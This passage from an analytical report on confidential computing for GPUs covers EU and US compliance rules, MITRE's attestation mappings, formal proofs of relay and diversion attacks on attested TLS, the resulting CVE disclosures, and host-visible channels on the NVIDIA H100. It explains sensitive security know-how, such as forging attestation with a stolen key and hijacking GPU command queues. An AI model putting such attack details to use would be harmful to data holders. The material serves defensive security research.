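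The EDPB adopted this version in June 2021, before NVIDIA announced Hopper. A supporter of confidential computing could now argue that the case no longer describes the hospital, because its wording concerns a *provider* that needs readable data. With an attested GPU, only the chip needs readable data, and the company's staff can work without it. An opponent could reply that the chip is in the company's building, and the authorities could order the company to help them get inside it.

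The EDPB's case on encrypted backups helps decide between these readings because it lists the conditions encryption must meet to count as effective. Attested processing meets only some of them.

| EDPB condition for encrypted backups | The hospital's records on an attested GPU |
|---|---|
| The exporter encrypts the data strongly before sending it | Met |
| The encryption withstands the foreign authorities' resources for as long as secrecy matters | Plausible for the stored files, doubtful for a chip whose maker excludes physical attacks |
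| Someone has verified the implementation, for example by certification, and it has no known vulnerabilities | Hard to meet, given the missing certification |
| The keys stay with the exporter or a trusted entity in Europe or a country with equivalent protection | Met until the broker releases the key to a CVM abroad |

The EDPB does accept one method of computing on data that no single provider can read. The exporter splits the data between independent processors in different countries, so that none can interpret its share. The computation must be secure against "active adversaries", and there must be no evidence that the countries' authorities work together. Because ANSSI doubts that confidential computing protects against hostile administrators, a single attested server does not meet that standard.

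Attested processing therefore weakens the reasoning behind the EDPB's negative conclusion, but it does not meet the conditions the EDPB set for other techniques. A hospital could reasonably present attestation as one of several safeguards for a transfer, but relying on it alone would be legally risky.

In July 2023, the European Commission decided that American companies certified under a new framework offer adequate protection. While that decision stands, a hospital that uses one of those companies does not need extra safeguards to satisfy the transfer rules. However, the EDPB notes that Article 32 can require the same safeguards even under such a decision, or when the data never leaves Europe.

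### Data the host cannot read

A ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, may mean that some of these duties do not apply to the cloud company. *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), decided on 4 September 2025 and usually called *EDPS v SRB*, concerned whether the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, should have told people that it had sent pseudonymised data to a third party. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and somebody keeps the information that links the two. The SRB had sent the data while running a procedure to compensate a bank's shareholders and creditors.

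The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains. The SRB still had to inform people, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

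A cloud company could extend this reasoning to confidential computing by arguing that, if it holds only encrypted records and has no realistic way to decrypt them, they are not personal data in its hands. This is an inference, because the ruling did not concern encrypted processing, and it depends on the disputed question of whether the company can decrypt the records. The argument would usually fail under the DSK's advice to assume that the company can reach the data. It would be stronger if the hospital ran its own broker and could inspect everything in the CVM, including the start-up firmware.

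Even if the company won the argument, the hospital would keep its own duties. It can identify its patients, so the records remain personal data in its hands, and it must still tell patients who receives them and protect them as Article 32 requires. The company could also argue that, because it held no personal data, it was not a processor and owed none of the duties in Article 28. If a newly discovered flaw in the chip then made the records readable, they could become personal data in the company's hands again, and the hospital might have no suitable contract with it.

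### Finance and health rules

European financial rules explicitly mention data in use. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is in force, sets out detailed requirements under DORA. The passage reproduced in Advisera's *Article 6* requires each firm's encryption policy to include rules for "the encryption of data in use, where necessary". If such encryption is impossible, the firm must process the data in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures.

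A TEE fits this wording well, but "where necessary" leaves much of the decision to the firm. A recital (an explanatory passage in the regulation), republished by Springlex (2024), bases that decision on the firm's classification of its data and its assessment of technology risks. One bank might conclude that payment records need protection in memory, and another that its existing access controls are enough. Attestation can show that the first bank applied its policy to a given machine, but not whether the second bank's assessment was sound.

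In December 2025, a product maker asked European supervisors whether DORA requires encryption of data in use, saying it wanted to make its product "DORA compliant". EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, rejected the question (*3476*) without answering yes or no, on the grounds that Article 6 was already clear. Under that article, the answer depends on each customer's risks, so a vendor cannot honestly promise that a confidential GPU satisfies the duty for every bank.

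American hospitals must follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the country's health-privacy law. The rule covers electronic health information and includes technical safeguards for encryption, audit records, integrity, authentication and transmission. Some of its specifications are "required" and others "addressable". A hospital must adopt an addressable specification if it is reasonable and appropriate. If it isn't, the hospital must document why and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. The US health department proposed in January 2025 to remove most of this flexibility, but MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) still describes the rule as having both categories.

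The compliance annex to the framework by Spina and colleagues matches eight HIPAA provisions, four of them addressable, to attestation evidence. For example, it lists memory encryption in a TEE as evidence for the addressable provision on encryption and decryption. The annex leaves the hospital to decide what is reasonable and appropriate.

One of the eight provisions, from HIPAA, requires a hospital to authenticate any "person or entity" that seeks access to health information. The annex offers only evidence that a remote machine is genuine and that the encrypted connection ends at that machine. This is useful when the entity is a server, but it doesn't show whether the person logging in is the doctor whose password they typed.

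### How many controls attestation can reach

MITRE's annex gives the most concrete public estimate of how much compliance work attestation can support. It covers five sets of requirements: HIPAA, the payment-card standard PCI DSS, the accounting framework SOC 2, and two catalogues from the US standards institute NIST. One NIST catalogue, SP 800-171, contains 110 controls for contractors who handle sensitive government information. MITRE says attestation provides relevant evidence for "approximately 21" of them, or 19%, but the table that follows lists only 13, or 12%.

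The draft does not explain the gap. By either figure, more than four-fifths of the controls need other evidence, and 12% is safer to quote because a reader can check it row by row. The share also does not measure security, because the annex does not weight the controls. One control that keeps an administrator out of the records could matter more for security than a dozen about paperwork.

MITRE explains that the share is small because the annex leaves out staff training, background checks, incident plans, risk assessments and anything else that depends on human judgement. The annex also leaves out physical security, so the hospital would still need an ordinary audit of the building.

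Only six of the 13 rows draw evidence from the hardware layer. The other seven depend on software fingerprints, monitoring inside the operating system, or signed logs. Many organisations already monitor files and restrict network connections on ordinary servers, so they could gather similar evidence without a TEE, although a TEE makes it harder for an administrator to forge. None of the 13 rows mentions a GPU.

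The annex includes no GDPR or DORA articles. A European hospital would have to write its own mapping, and GDPR Article 32 would be hard to map because it requires "appropriate" security measures, which is a judgement about risk. MITRE describes the annex as illustrative, disclaims any certification, and says that attestation evidence complements formal audits but does not replace them.

Two of the three organisations behind MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* sell related technology. The paper describes Fr0ntierX as the developer of Polaris, a confidential-computing platform, and Invary as a provider of software that checks the core of an operating system while it runs. Six of the framework's twelve authors work for these companies and six for MITRE. Companies that build such products know what the evidence can contain, but they also benefit if auditors accept it. Reviewers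 without a commercial interest would therefore have been especially useful in judging what deserves full marks. Public comments on the draft closed on 31 August 2026.

The annex marks all 30 entries in its tables for PCI DSS, SOC 2 and the other NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, as "Full". MITRE uses this mark when evidence "directly and completely" satisfies a control's technical requirements as written. The lower marks, "partial" and "supportive", appear only in a supplementary table about a separate system for identifying software. It seems unlikely that the evidence completely satisfies 30 controls from three different standards, and MITRE warns that auditors may interpret the requirements differently.

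### A full mark on broken hardware

PCI DSS requirement 3.5.1 shows how much a full mark establishes. MITRE summarises the requirement as protecting stored account data with strong cryptography. The evidence for it is memory encryption, managed keys, and a rule that releases keys only to machines that pass attestation. Suppose the hospital keeps patients' card details on its rented server, and an administrator at the cloud company has extracted the signing key from a genuine processor.

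The administrator starts the hospital's software on an unprotected machine and uses the stolen key to sign a report with all the expected fingerprints. The report includes the verifier's fresh nonce, so it doesn't look like a replay. The signature and certificates are valid, so the verifier accepts them. The broker then releases the decryption key, and the administrator copies it from ordinary memory. More frequent checks do not help much, because the same machine also produces the later evidence about its own operating system.

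In MITRE's design, the verifier can issue a signed statement for each control, listing the evidence and an expiry time. In this case it would issue a valid statement that requirement 3.5.1 has full coverage, and could renew it every minute. An auditor who inspected the disk would also find strong encryption. The control would keep passing while the administrator read the card numbers, until somebody discovered the theft and the manufacturer revoked the certificate.

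Another full mark, for protecting audit logs from modification, would be easier to justify after the same attack because the log would still be tamper-evident. It would preserve the forged reports, which could help investigators later but would not have kept the administrator out.

Other audit checks share this weakness. An auditor who checks a firewall's settings would also miss a hidden flaw in its chip. Signed statements at least reveal common mistakes, such as a GPU that someone left in ordinary mode, much sooner than an annual visit would. They are better evidence than a screenshot, as long as the auditor remembers that every statement depends on the same root of trust.

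MITRE plans for the next version to combine individual statements into a single signed claim, such as "CMMC Level 2 – all mapped technical controls PASS". CMMC is the US defence department's certification scheme, and Level 2 requires all 110 of the NIST controls discussed above. A buyer might take the claim to mean that a supplier had met Level 2, although it would cover only the mapped controls.

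The annex handles the independence test better, because each signed statement can record whether the check depended on the cloud company. MITRE says some requirements, including certain sovereign-cloud rules, need evidence independent of that company. An auditor who enforced those requirements would reject some genuine records because they depend on the company.

### When a duty creates the protection

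A legal duty may be the only reason anyone installs the protection, which critics who dismiss compliance as paperwork have to account for. A hospital choosing for itself will mostly consider its own losses, but patients also suffer when their records leak. Article 32 addresses this by tying the measures to the risk for the people concerned. Violations can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

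A legal duty can change the hospital's decision. In the hospital example, which uses invented figures, confidential computing reduced the hospital's expected loss by €151,000 a year. If it costs €200,000, the hospital will not buy it. But if patients bear additional losses of the same size as the hospital's, the total reduction is €302,000, and a law requiring the purchase produces a net benefit of €102,000.

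The hospital's legal duty provides most of the protection only if it covers the release of keys. If the broker releases the key whatever the report contains, the hospital's reduction is only €11,000, or €22,000 with the patients' share. A hospital that spent €50,000 on confidential mode and monthly reports to satisfy a loosely worded rule would then leave itself and its patients €28,000 worse off in total, and it might also become complacent.

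German healthcare has a duty that could work this way. Rödl & Partner (2025) report that, since 1 July 2025, the health sector has needed a C5 Type 2 report for cloud computing. In this report, an auditor finds that controls worked over a period of time, which is more demanding than a check on a single day. Accountants also call such a report an attestation, but it is different from the kind signed by a chip.

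Once auditors begin to apply C5:2026, this duty will add the BSI's criteria on confidential computing to audits of clouds that handle German health data. A cloud company that had never let customers verify a TEE would have a commercial reason to start. The resulting protection depends on how auditors treat a provider that offers no confidential computing, or only the weakest grade of attestation. KolTEQ's summary includes no minimum grade. If auditors accept weak attestation, many providers may offer nothing stronger, because stronger grades require them to give up control.

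### Whose law reaches the operator

Vendors have begun to present confidential computing as a route to digital sovereignty, which usually means freedom from foreign control. Europeans worry mainly about American cloud companies. Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, points out that these companies are subject to American laws that apply abroad, such as the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The American government may therefore be able to demand data that they store in Europe.

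theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* makes the case against the vendors' claim at length. The analyst behind it accepts that confidential computing solves a real problem, but argues that it mainly affects who can see the data. It does not change who can compel the operator, who controls updates, who supplies the chips or who can shut the service down. He gives the technology partial credit on who holds the keys, if customers keep them in their own country. He also discloses that his firm builds AI systems for customers to run on their own infrastructure, so he is selling an alternative.

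His distinction is valid, but it can make a real benefit easy to miss. The protection changes what a foreign order can achieve, depending on who receives the order and what it demands.

| Foreign order | Likely effect on the hospital |
|---|---|
| The cloud company must hand over stored records | The authorities receive encrypted files, because the hospital holds the key |
| The cloud company must help read records in use | They succeed if the company can defeat the TEE, perhaps through physical access or start-up firmware it supplies |
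| The chip maker must sign altered firmware or hand over root keys | A compromised machine could pass attestation |
| The cloud company must stop the service | The hospital loses its GPU, and encryption does not help |

Confidential computing helps most with an order for stored records, because the hospital controls the key and complying is technically much harder than simply handing the records over. Attestation cannot show whether a particular law allows the authorities to compel that extra work. According to ANSSI, confidential computing does not protect against attackers who can coerce suppliers, so a customer who fears such orders should not expect the TEE to stop them.

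France's cloud certification scheme, SecNumCloud, covers protection from non-European law in section 19.6 of its rules. The American think tank ITIF (2025) reports that the scheme requires cloud companies to keep data in the EU, provide support from EU-based staff and limit non-EU shareholders to below 25%. ITIF considers these requirements protectionist because they effectively exclude foreign providers. ANSSI, the agency that runs the scheme, states that confidential computing is not enough on its own to meet section 19.6. This makes sense even if the hardware is flawless, because encrypting a GPU's traffic doesn't change who owns the company that operates it.

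German authorities leave more room for technical measures. Thuringia's data-protection regulator, TLfDI, considers the EDPB's safeguards relevant when a foreign parent company might expose a European cloud to demands for access. The cloud company could instead show that it is sufficiently independent of its parent, legally and in practice, but TLfDI knows of no working example. The BSI's separate criteria for cloud autonomy use C5 as their security baseline. A provider that passed C5's criteria on confidential computing would have met a precondition for autonomy but would still have to prove the rest.

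Changing the cloud company does not remove every foreign dependency. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) argues that European sovereignty fails because Europeans have to trust chip makers outside Europe. A French-owned cloud with French staff would still need NVIDIA's certificates and firmware for the hospital's H100. The hospital would also need them if it followed theCUBE's advice and bought its own machine, although it would then control the building and could keep running if a foreign cloud company withdrew.

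Sardar also warns that an attacker can relay a connection to a machine anywhere in the world. A report that identifies a genuine chip does not necessarily show where the chip is. That matters for the GDPR's transfer rules, which depend on where the data goes. The hospital could hold a valid report and still have to take the cloud company's word that its patients' records were in Frankfurt.

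## What formal proofs show about the attestation protocols

Even if the hospital's chips are sound, its broker has to send the decryption key over a network that the cloud company controls, so the broker must verify that its connection ends at the machine that signed the report. Whether it can do so depends on the protocol, the sequence of messages the two sides exchange. Researchers can analyze a protocol mathematically without using any hardware.

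### How a protocol proof works

Researchers first model each message in the protocol, who sends it, and what each side checks before continuing. They assume an attacker with full control of the network, who can read, block, reorder and replace messages but can't decrypt anything without the right key. They also state goals, for example that the attacker never learns the hospital's key. A tool such as ProVerif then tries to prove that no sequence of messages violates a goal, or to find one that does, though sometimes it can do neither.

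A proof can cover far more situations than any tester could try, but it applies only to the model of the protocol. If a programmer forgets one of the checks, the product can fail even though the proof is correct. A proof also doesn't account for secrets leaked by the chip unless the researchers assume that the attacker has them. Counterexamples also need careful interpretation, because an attack in the model may rely on a capability that few real attackers have.

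ProVerif does symbolic analysis, which treats encryption as unbreakable. Computational analysis treats messages as strings of bits and calculates an attacker's chance of success. *LURK-T* (2025), a design for using remotely held keys in secure connections, includes both kinds of analysis because no known theorem shows that a symbolic proof about such connections also holds in the computational setting. Symbolic attacks carry over more reliably than symbolic proofs, because stronger encryption won't stop an attack that works against perfect encryption.

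### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, opens with a handshake in which the two sides exchange public values and derive a shared secret from them. The server also sends a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for its name. Both sides then compute a handshake key, which protects the rest of the handshake, and an application key, which protects everything afterwards. In the hospital's case, that would include the key to the patient records.

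With ordinary TLS, the broker learns the server's name but nothing about its hardware or software. Attested TLS adds the signed evidence, which the server can produce at three times. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) summarises the results for each.

| When the server produces evidence | Example | Attacks found by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel's RA-TLS | Replay and diversion |
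| During the handshake | An IETF draft known as TLS-a | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | A later IETF draft that Sardar helped write | None known |

In a replay, the attacker presents old evidence as new. In a diversion, the attacker sends the client's connection to a genuine protected machine that the client did not choose. In a relay, the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while the client's encrypted connection ends at another.

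### Genuine software in the wrong place

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, modelled RA-TLS and TLS-a. In both protocols, the server sends attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The client learns what software is running but loses a certificate authority's assurance about whose server it is. According to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM (2026), the measurements also omit the server's hostname, so a connection meant for one data centre can end in another.

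Sardar (2025) gave the IETF a scorecard of eleven goals, of which RA-TLS met four and TLS-a met five. Both kept the evidence intact and protected the relevant keys, but neither authenticated the server or tied the evidence to a particular connection. RA-TLS also did not ensure that the evidence was fresh.

A diverted connection still reaches a real TEE running the software the hospital approved, so the attacker can't read the records without breaking into that machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving who owns a machine, therefore treats diversion as a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. This is reasonable for secrecy, but it leaves out the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad, which diversion could breach even if nobody reads the records.

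### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet studied relay in a paper accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference. They started from a version of TLS-a with diversion already fixed, so any remaining failure had to be a separate problem. Relay is more serious than diversion because the attacker can receive the data on an ordinary machine and read it.

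The usual defence is to put something specific to the connection into the report before the hardware signs it. The three researchers tested seven choices against a goal that fits on one line:

$$\text{Client}(e,x)\;\wedge\;\text{Server}(e,y)\;\Rightarrow\;x=y$$

Here *e* is the evidence, *x* is the key the client holds when it accepts that evidence, and *y* is the key held by the server that produced it. If the two keys always match, nobody can stand between the client and the attested machine. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), the source of the results below, checks this for the shared secret, the handshake key and the application key, in increasing order of strength.

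| What the report includes | Tied to shared secret | Tied to handshake key | Tied to application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| Server's public key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | No | No | No |
| Early exporter, a value TLS derives near the start of the handshake | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
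| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' proposed repair | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the repair does not reach the application key, which is the one that would protect the hospital's secret. The order of events explains why:

$$k_{\text{app}}=f\big(g^{xy},\;H(\text{all messages up to the server's last handshake message})\big)$$

In this formula, *g*<sup>*xy*</sup> is the shared secret and *H* computes a fingerprint. The evidence is one of the messages that go into the fingerprint, so the server has to send it before the application key exists. A server that attests after the handshake doesn't have this problem. More generally, Sardar concludes that attestation during the handshake *may* be unable to reach the application key without further assumptions.

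The models cover only handshakes in which the server alone authenticates itself, and they leave out connections that start from a key the two sides already share. None of the goals concerns the link between a CVM and its GPU.

### What a relay attacker needs

If the report includes only a nonce, an attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine machine without stealing anything from it. If the report also includes the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE.

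CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is an example of this harder case. It describes a flaw in Cocos AI, an open-source system for running AI jobs in CVMs. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors, and an attacker must first extract the private key that the CVM created for the connection. The entry has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), classes the attack as local and highly complex.

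The Cocos developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding in *TLS and TEEs*. They write that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, and that every connection gets a new key and a new report, so an attacker would have to obtain each key in time to use it. But they concede that the protocol's security depends entirely on the key staying in the TEE, and that attestation gives no further protection once the key leaks.

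*TEE Anchor* classes designs that include the server's certificate in the report as robust against relay, on the assumption that the TEE keeps its key secret. Sardar, who considers what happens if the key is exposed, classes them as vulnerable. The two don't really disagree about the technical facts.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) add in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that an attacker might guess a badly generated key without extracting it. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, and a signed report does not show how software generated the key. This doesn't establish that anyone has broken an attested connection that way.

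The Cocos flaw adds the most risk for the hospital when an administrator can recover one small key from the CVM but not much else. An administrator who can't extract anything gains nothing from the flaw, and one who can read all the CVM's memory doesn't need it, because they could wait for the records to arrive there.

Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for other flaws and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because two attacks on their list, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, have no score. Both need physical access, which chip makers exclude from their threat models, so the missing scores don't mean that the attacks are harmless.

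### Meta's system and the later disclosures

Private Processing, the best-known product on the researchers' list, is Meta's system for running AI features such as message summaries on private WhatsApp chats. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The user's phone checks the AMD report. When the confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, it checks the GPU and shuts down if the check fails. The phone therefore has assurance about the GPU only if it has reached the right CVM.

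Before the relay findings became public, Meta had hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a problem with freshness. An attacker who compromised a single session could have reused its report indefinitely to pose as a genuine Meta server to every user who connected. Meta fixed this. When each connection requires fresh evidence, an attacker who steals the key to one connection can intercept only that one.

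The review missed the relay problem, and Sardar cites this in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* as a reason for formal analysis. In August he listed Meta's design among those that include only the client's TLS nonce. By September, he and his colleagues had reclassified Meta's updated specification as including an attestation nonce and a public key. The October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a report that contains the fingerprint of a new public key and a nonce from the client. A relay attack on that design should require a key stolen from the CVM. This is a real improvement, but Sardar and colleagues still class the system as vulnerable.

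In July 2026, Sardar announced that more disclosures would follow. By 9 August he expected seven further CVEs. The September draft lists 14 published entries and 26 under review, of which developers had confirmed eight. The severity scores for those 26 are the researchers' own estimates.

The published total overstates the number of separate relay flaws. Three of the 14 entries record the same Cocos problem in different databases. Seven come from one company, Privasys, which published separate notices for several software packages. Another entry concerns a Cocos verifier that could accept evidence with an empty data field, and another concerns Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems, which could miss a substituted software image. A hospital would want to fix such bugs, but they don't show that attestation during the handshake is unsound in principle.

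Among the vendors that responded, Edgeless Systems published a notice about relay attacks on Contrast on 29 July, and Privasys switched two packages from attestation during the handshake to attestation after it on 4 September. Cocos planned to adopt the researchers' fix first and explore attestation after the handshake later.

### Is the hardware still sound?

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of building a connection, and that the hardware and remote attestation remain intact. He was responding to news coverage that suggested the research had broken confidential computing itself. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, and his article ends with an offer of a free trial.

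He is right about what the proofs cover. The models assume that the hardware signs honest reports, so the proofs can't show whether it does. For the same reason, they don't support his statement that Intel's and AMD's hardware still does what its makers claim.

Van Lare also presents Anjuna's design as consistent with the researchers' advice, but Sardar recommends opening the connection and then attesting over it. Anjuna instead attests each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the connection from that secret, so an impostor without the secret can't join.

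This could work well, but someone still has to deliver the secret to the right TEE. The natural method is to encrypt it with a public key in the evidence, as the composite format by Kostal and colleagues allows. If the matching private key leaks, an attacker can decrypt the secret. Anjuna's approach would then rest on much the same assumption as Cocos AI's, though perhaps the assumption would need to hold less often. Van Lare's article offers no formal proof of the design.

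The evidence for attesting after the handshake is stronger but incomplete. "No known attacks" is a weaker result than a proof, and Sardar describes the analysis of the draft as still under way. He believes the draft can tie attestation evidence to the application key, but he is a co-author and has a professional interest in its success.

### Load balancers that end the connection

Both remedies run into a practical problem with load balancers, which large services usually put in front of their servers to spread the work. Many load balancers end the TLS connection themselves, decrypt each request, and send it on over a new connection. The client then shares its application key with the load balancer, not with the CVM.

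Attesting after the handshake doesn't solve this. The CVM can tie its evidence to its own connection with the load balancer, but the hospital uses a different one. MITRE's framework for continuous attestation has the same constraint because it ties evidence to the connection's public key.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to keep an encrypted channel intact between the client and the CVM when traffic passes through a load balancer. The load balancer can forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it, or the client can put a second encrypted channel inside the first and end it in the CVM. Alibaba's confidential AI service uses the second method to encrypt the contents of requests separately. Meta routes traffic through several layers of load balancers and proxies but keeps the attested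 TLS session intact between the phone and the TEE.

The second layer takes time. Gu, Chen and colleagues built a mechanism that avoids that layer, and in their tests it completed one-kilobyte requests in 57% to 66% less time than a design with nested connections. They were testing their own mechanism, on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, so the figures give only a rough idea of the delay on other systems.

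Van Lare's shared secret passes this test only if the client and the CVM use it to encrypt data inside the load balancer's connection. The hospital's broker can do something similar by encrypting the records' key for the CVM before sending it. But if doctors read the finished summaries through an ordinary web connection that the cloud company's load balancer decrypts, an administrator at that company could read them too, even though the CVM and GPU would still pass every check.

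The same gap affects compliance records. After a successful relay, the hospital's log would contain evidence that satisfies MITRE's HIPAA mapping for an encrypted connection to the attested machine, even though the connection ended elsewhere. An auditor would need to ask how the protocol ties the attestation to the connection, and whether anything in the network decrypts the traffic.

### How the standards groups responded

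The IETF has a working group for attested TLS called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Sardar describes it as the first group in the organisation's history with formal analysis in its charter. According to the charter in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the group "will engage with the research community" on formal analysis while it writes the specification, but the charter does not require a successful proof before publication.

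It also forbids the group from changing TLS's existing messages or how TLS derives keys. The researchers' fix changes the message a server uses to prove it holds its private key, so the fix may not be allowed. That makes attestation after the handshake more attractive.

The group did not rule out any approach at first. In November 2025, Paul Wouters, speaking as an IETF area director, told members to pick the best solution and said that "nothing is excluded at this point", according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived a trial implementation after its maintainers declared it vulnerable to relay attacks. The next day, the engineers behind TLS-a withdrew their draft.

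A successor to TLS-a, still in circulation in September, attests during the handshake and adds further checks afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later checks may prevent relay attacks, but argue that attesting during the handshake then adds complexity for no benefit. The repeated checks MITRE wants need an exchange after the handshake anyway.

The earlier check has an advantage because, as the Cocos developers point out, some application data can flow before a later attestation finishes. The hospital's broker could avoid this by withholding the key until the check passes, but an ordinary application might send a patient's name in its first message unless programmers changed it to wait.

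Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, some of whom wrote the criticised drafts, have since proposed common terms for when attestation happens and how evidence is tied to a connection, in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (2026). The proposal could help the two sides compare designs, but agreeing on terms won't settle which design is secure.

### Did openness expose the flaw?

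Open standards work helped the researchers by giving them published drafts with exact messages to model. They released their own models so that others could rerun them, and Sardar and colleagues report that several IETF participants reproduced the results, some with models of their own. There was also a single public draft to criticise, and it was eventually withdrawn.

They go too far in counting Germany's BSI among those who confirmed the findings. In the statement they quote, the agency says that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty and does not remove dependence on services such as key management. The agency doesn't mention relay or any protocol there.

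Openness came from published code and documentation as well as from standardisation. Cocos AI publishes its source code. Meta publishes a technical description of a system that it runs itself, which allowed the researchers to examine the design even though it was not an IETF standard. The researchers told the first vendor in October 2025, three months before they informed the IETF.

Openness did not prevent the flaw either. It remained through several versions of TLS-a, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's group had adopted a project that contained it. If the IETF had approved the draft before anyone modelled it, many more products might have copied the flaw.

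Sardar and colleagues suspect that closed products are more vulnerable than open ones because outsiders can't easily review them. That is plausible, but they offer no comparison to support it. A company could formally analyse its own protocol and fix a flaw without telling anyone. The hospital could not tell that company from one that had never done the analysis, unless the contract required the protocol and its formal model to be published.

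## What independent examination of the hardware has found

The protocol proofs assume that the chips keep their keys secret and sign accurate reports. Outsiders cannot easily check this for an NVIDIA GPU, because NVIDIA describes the general design but keeps most of the firmware and some of the software closed. Two teams examined the H100 anyway. Researchers from IBM and Ohio State University studied one on their own server, and CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tried to verify one on a Google Cloud machine. Certification laboratories usually see more of a product's design, but they publish much less.

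### Reconstructing a closed system

Gu and colleagues, the IBM and Ohio State team, started with NVIDIA's white papers, talks and patents. The patents contain more detail than the white papers, but NVIDIA worded them broadly enough to cover many designs, so they don't establish how the H100 works. The team therefore added code to the part of the driver that NVIDIA publishes to record which parts of the GPU it contacted. To study NVIDIA's closed programs, they replaced libraries those programs use, including the encryption library OpenSSL, with modified versions that recorded the calls. They then checked the recordings against the patents.

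The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and negotiates encryption keys. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts incoming commands, and copy engines encrypt and move large amounts of data. As outside researchers, Gu and colleagues could not determine which component produces and signs the attestation report. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to a 2023 conference talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. They consider the question unimportant for security because both components are inside the GPU's trusted area.

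The start-up sequence looks sound as far as the team could follow it. On some servers, a separate Microchip controller also checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware. The driver then places two more firmware images in ordinary memory, where the host could alter them. The GPU copies each image out of that memory before checking NVIDIA's signature, so an attacker can't swap the image after the check.

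The chain of five certificates begins with the device identity key in the chip's fuses. That key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. An NVIDIA authority called the provisioner signs the device identity key's certificate. The GPU model's certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate are above the provisioner's in the chain. The GPU supplies the lowest two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three.

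This arrangement limits the damage from a single stolen device key, because the thief could forge reports only from that GPU, and only until NVIDIA revoked its certificate. Someone who stole the provisioner's key could do much more harm by creating certificates for GPUs that never existed.

### What the host can still see

On an ordinary server, the host can read and change a GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. Confidential mode is supposed to close most of that window. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. Turning the mode on cut the share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, while 99.78% returned zero.

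NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 locations do, and the team asked it to explain why they need to stay visible. The test covered only reading, so a location that returns zero might still accept a command that the host writes to it.

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data reaches the GPU and looked for anything that a hostile host could read or change. The CVM and the GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret and use different keys for different kinds of traffic. CENSUS also counted 44 keys, though both counts probably rest on the same published driver code.

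| Route | Protection | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | Message headers and queue positions, which the host can also change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted contents | A counter that moves when an error occurs |
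| Unified memory, which lets CPU and GPU share one set of addresses | Encrypted contents and signed set-up commands | Queue positions and completion signals in the set-up channel |
| Wiping of freed memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host can change |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on the GPU | Unknown | Unknown |

The first route has the clearest weakness. An attacker on the host can find its queues by searching for a memory page that begins with its own address. The queue headers can reveal the type of command. The attacker might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions. On the memory-wiping route, a false completion signal could perhaps lead the driver to treat memory as clean before it has been wiped.

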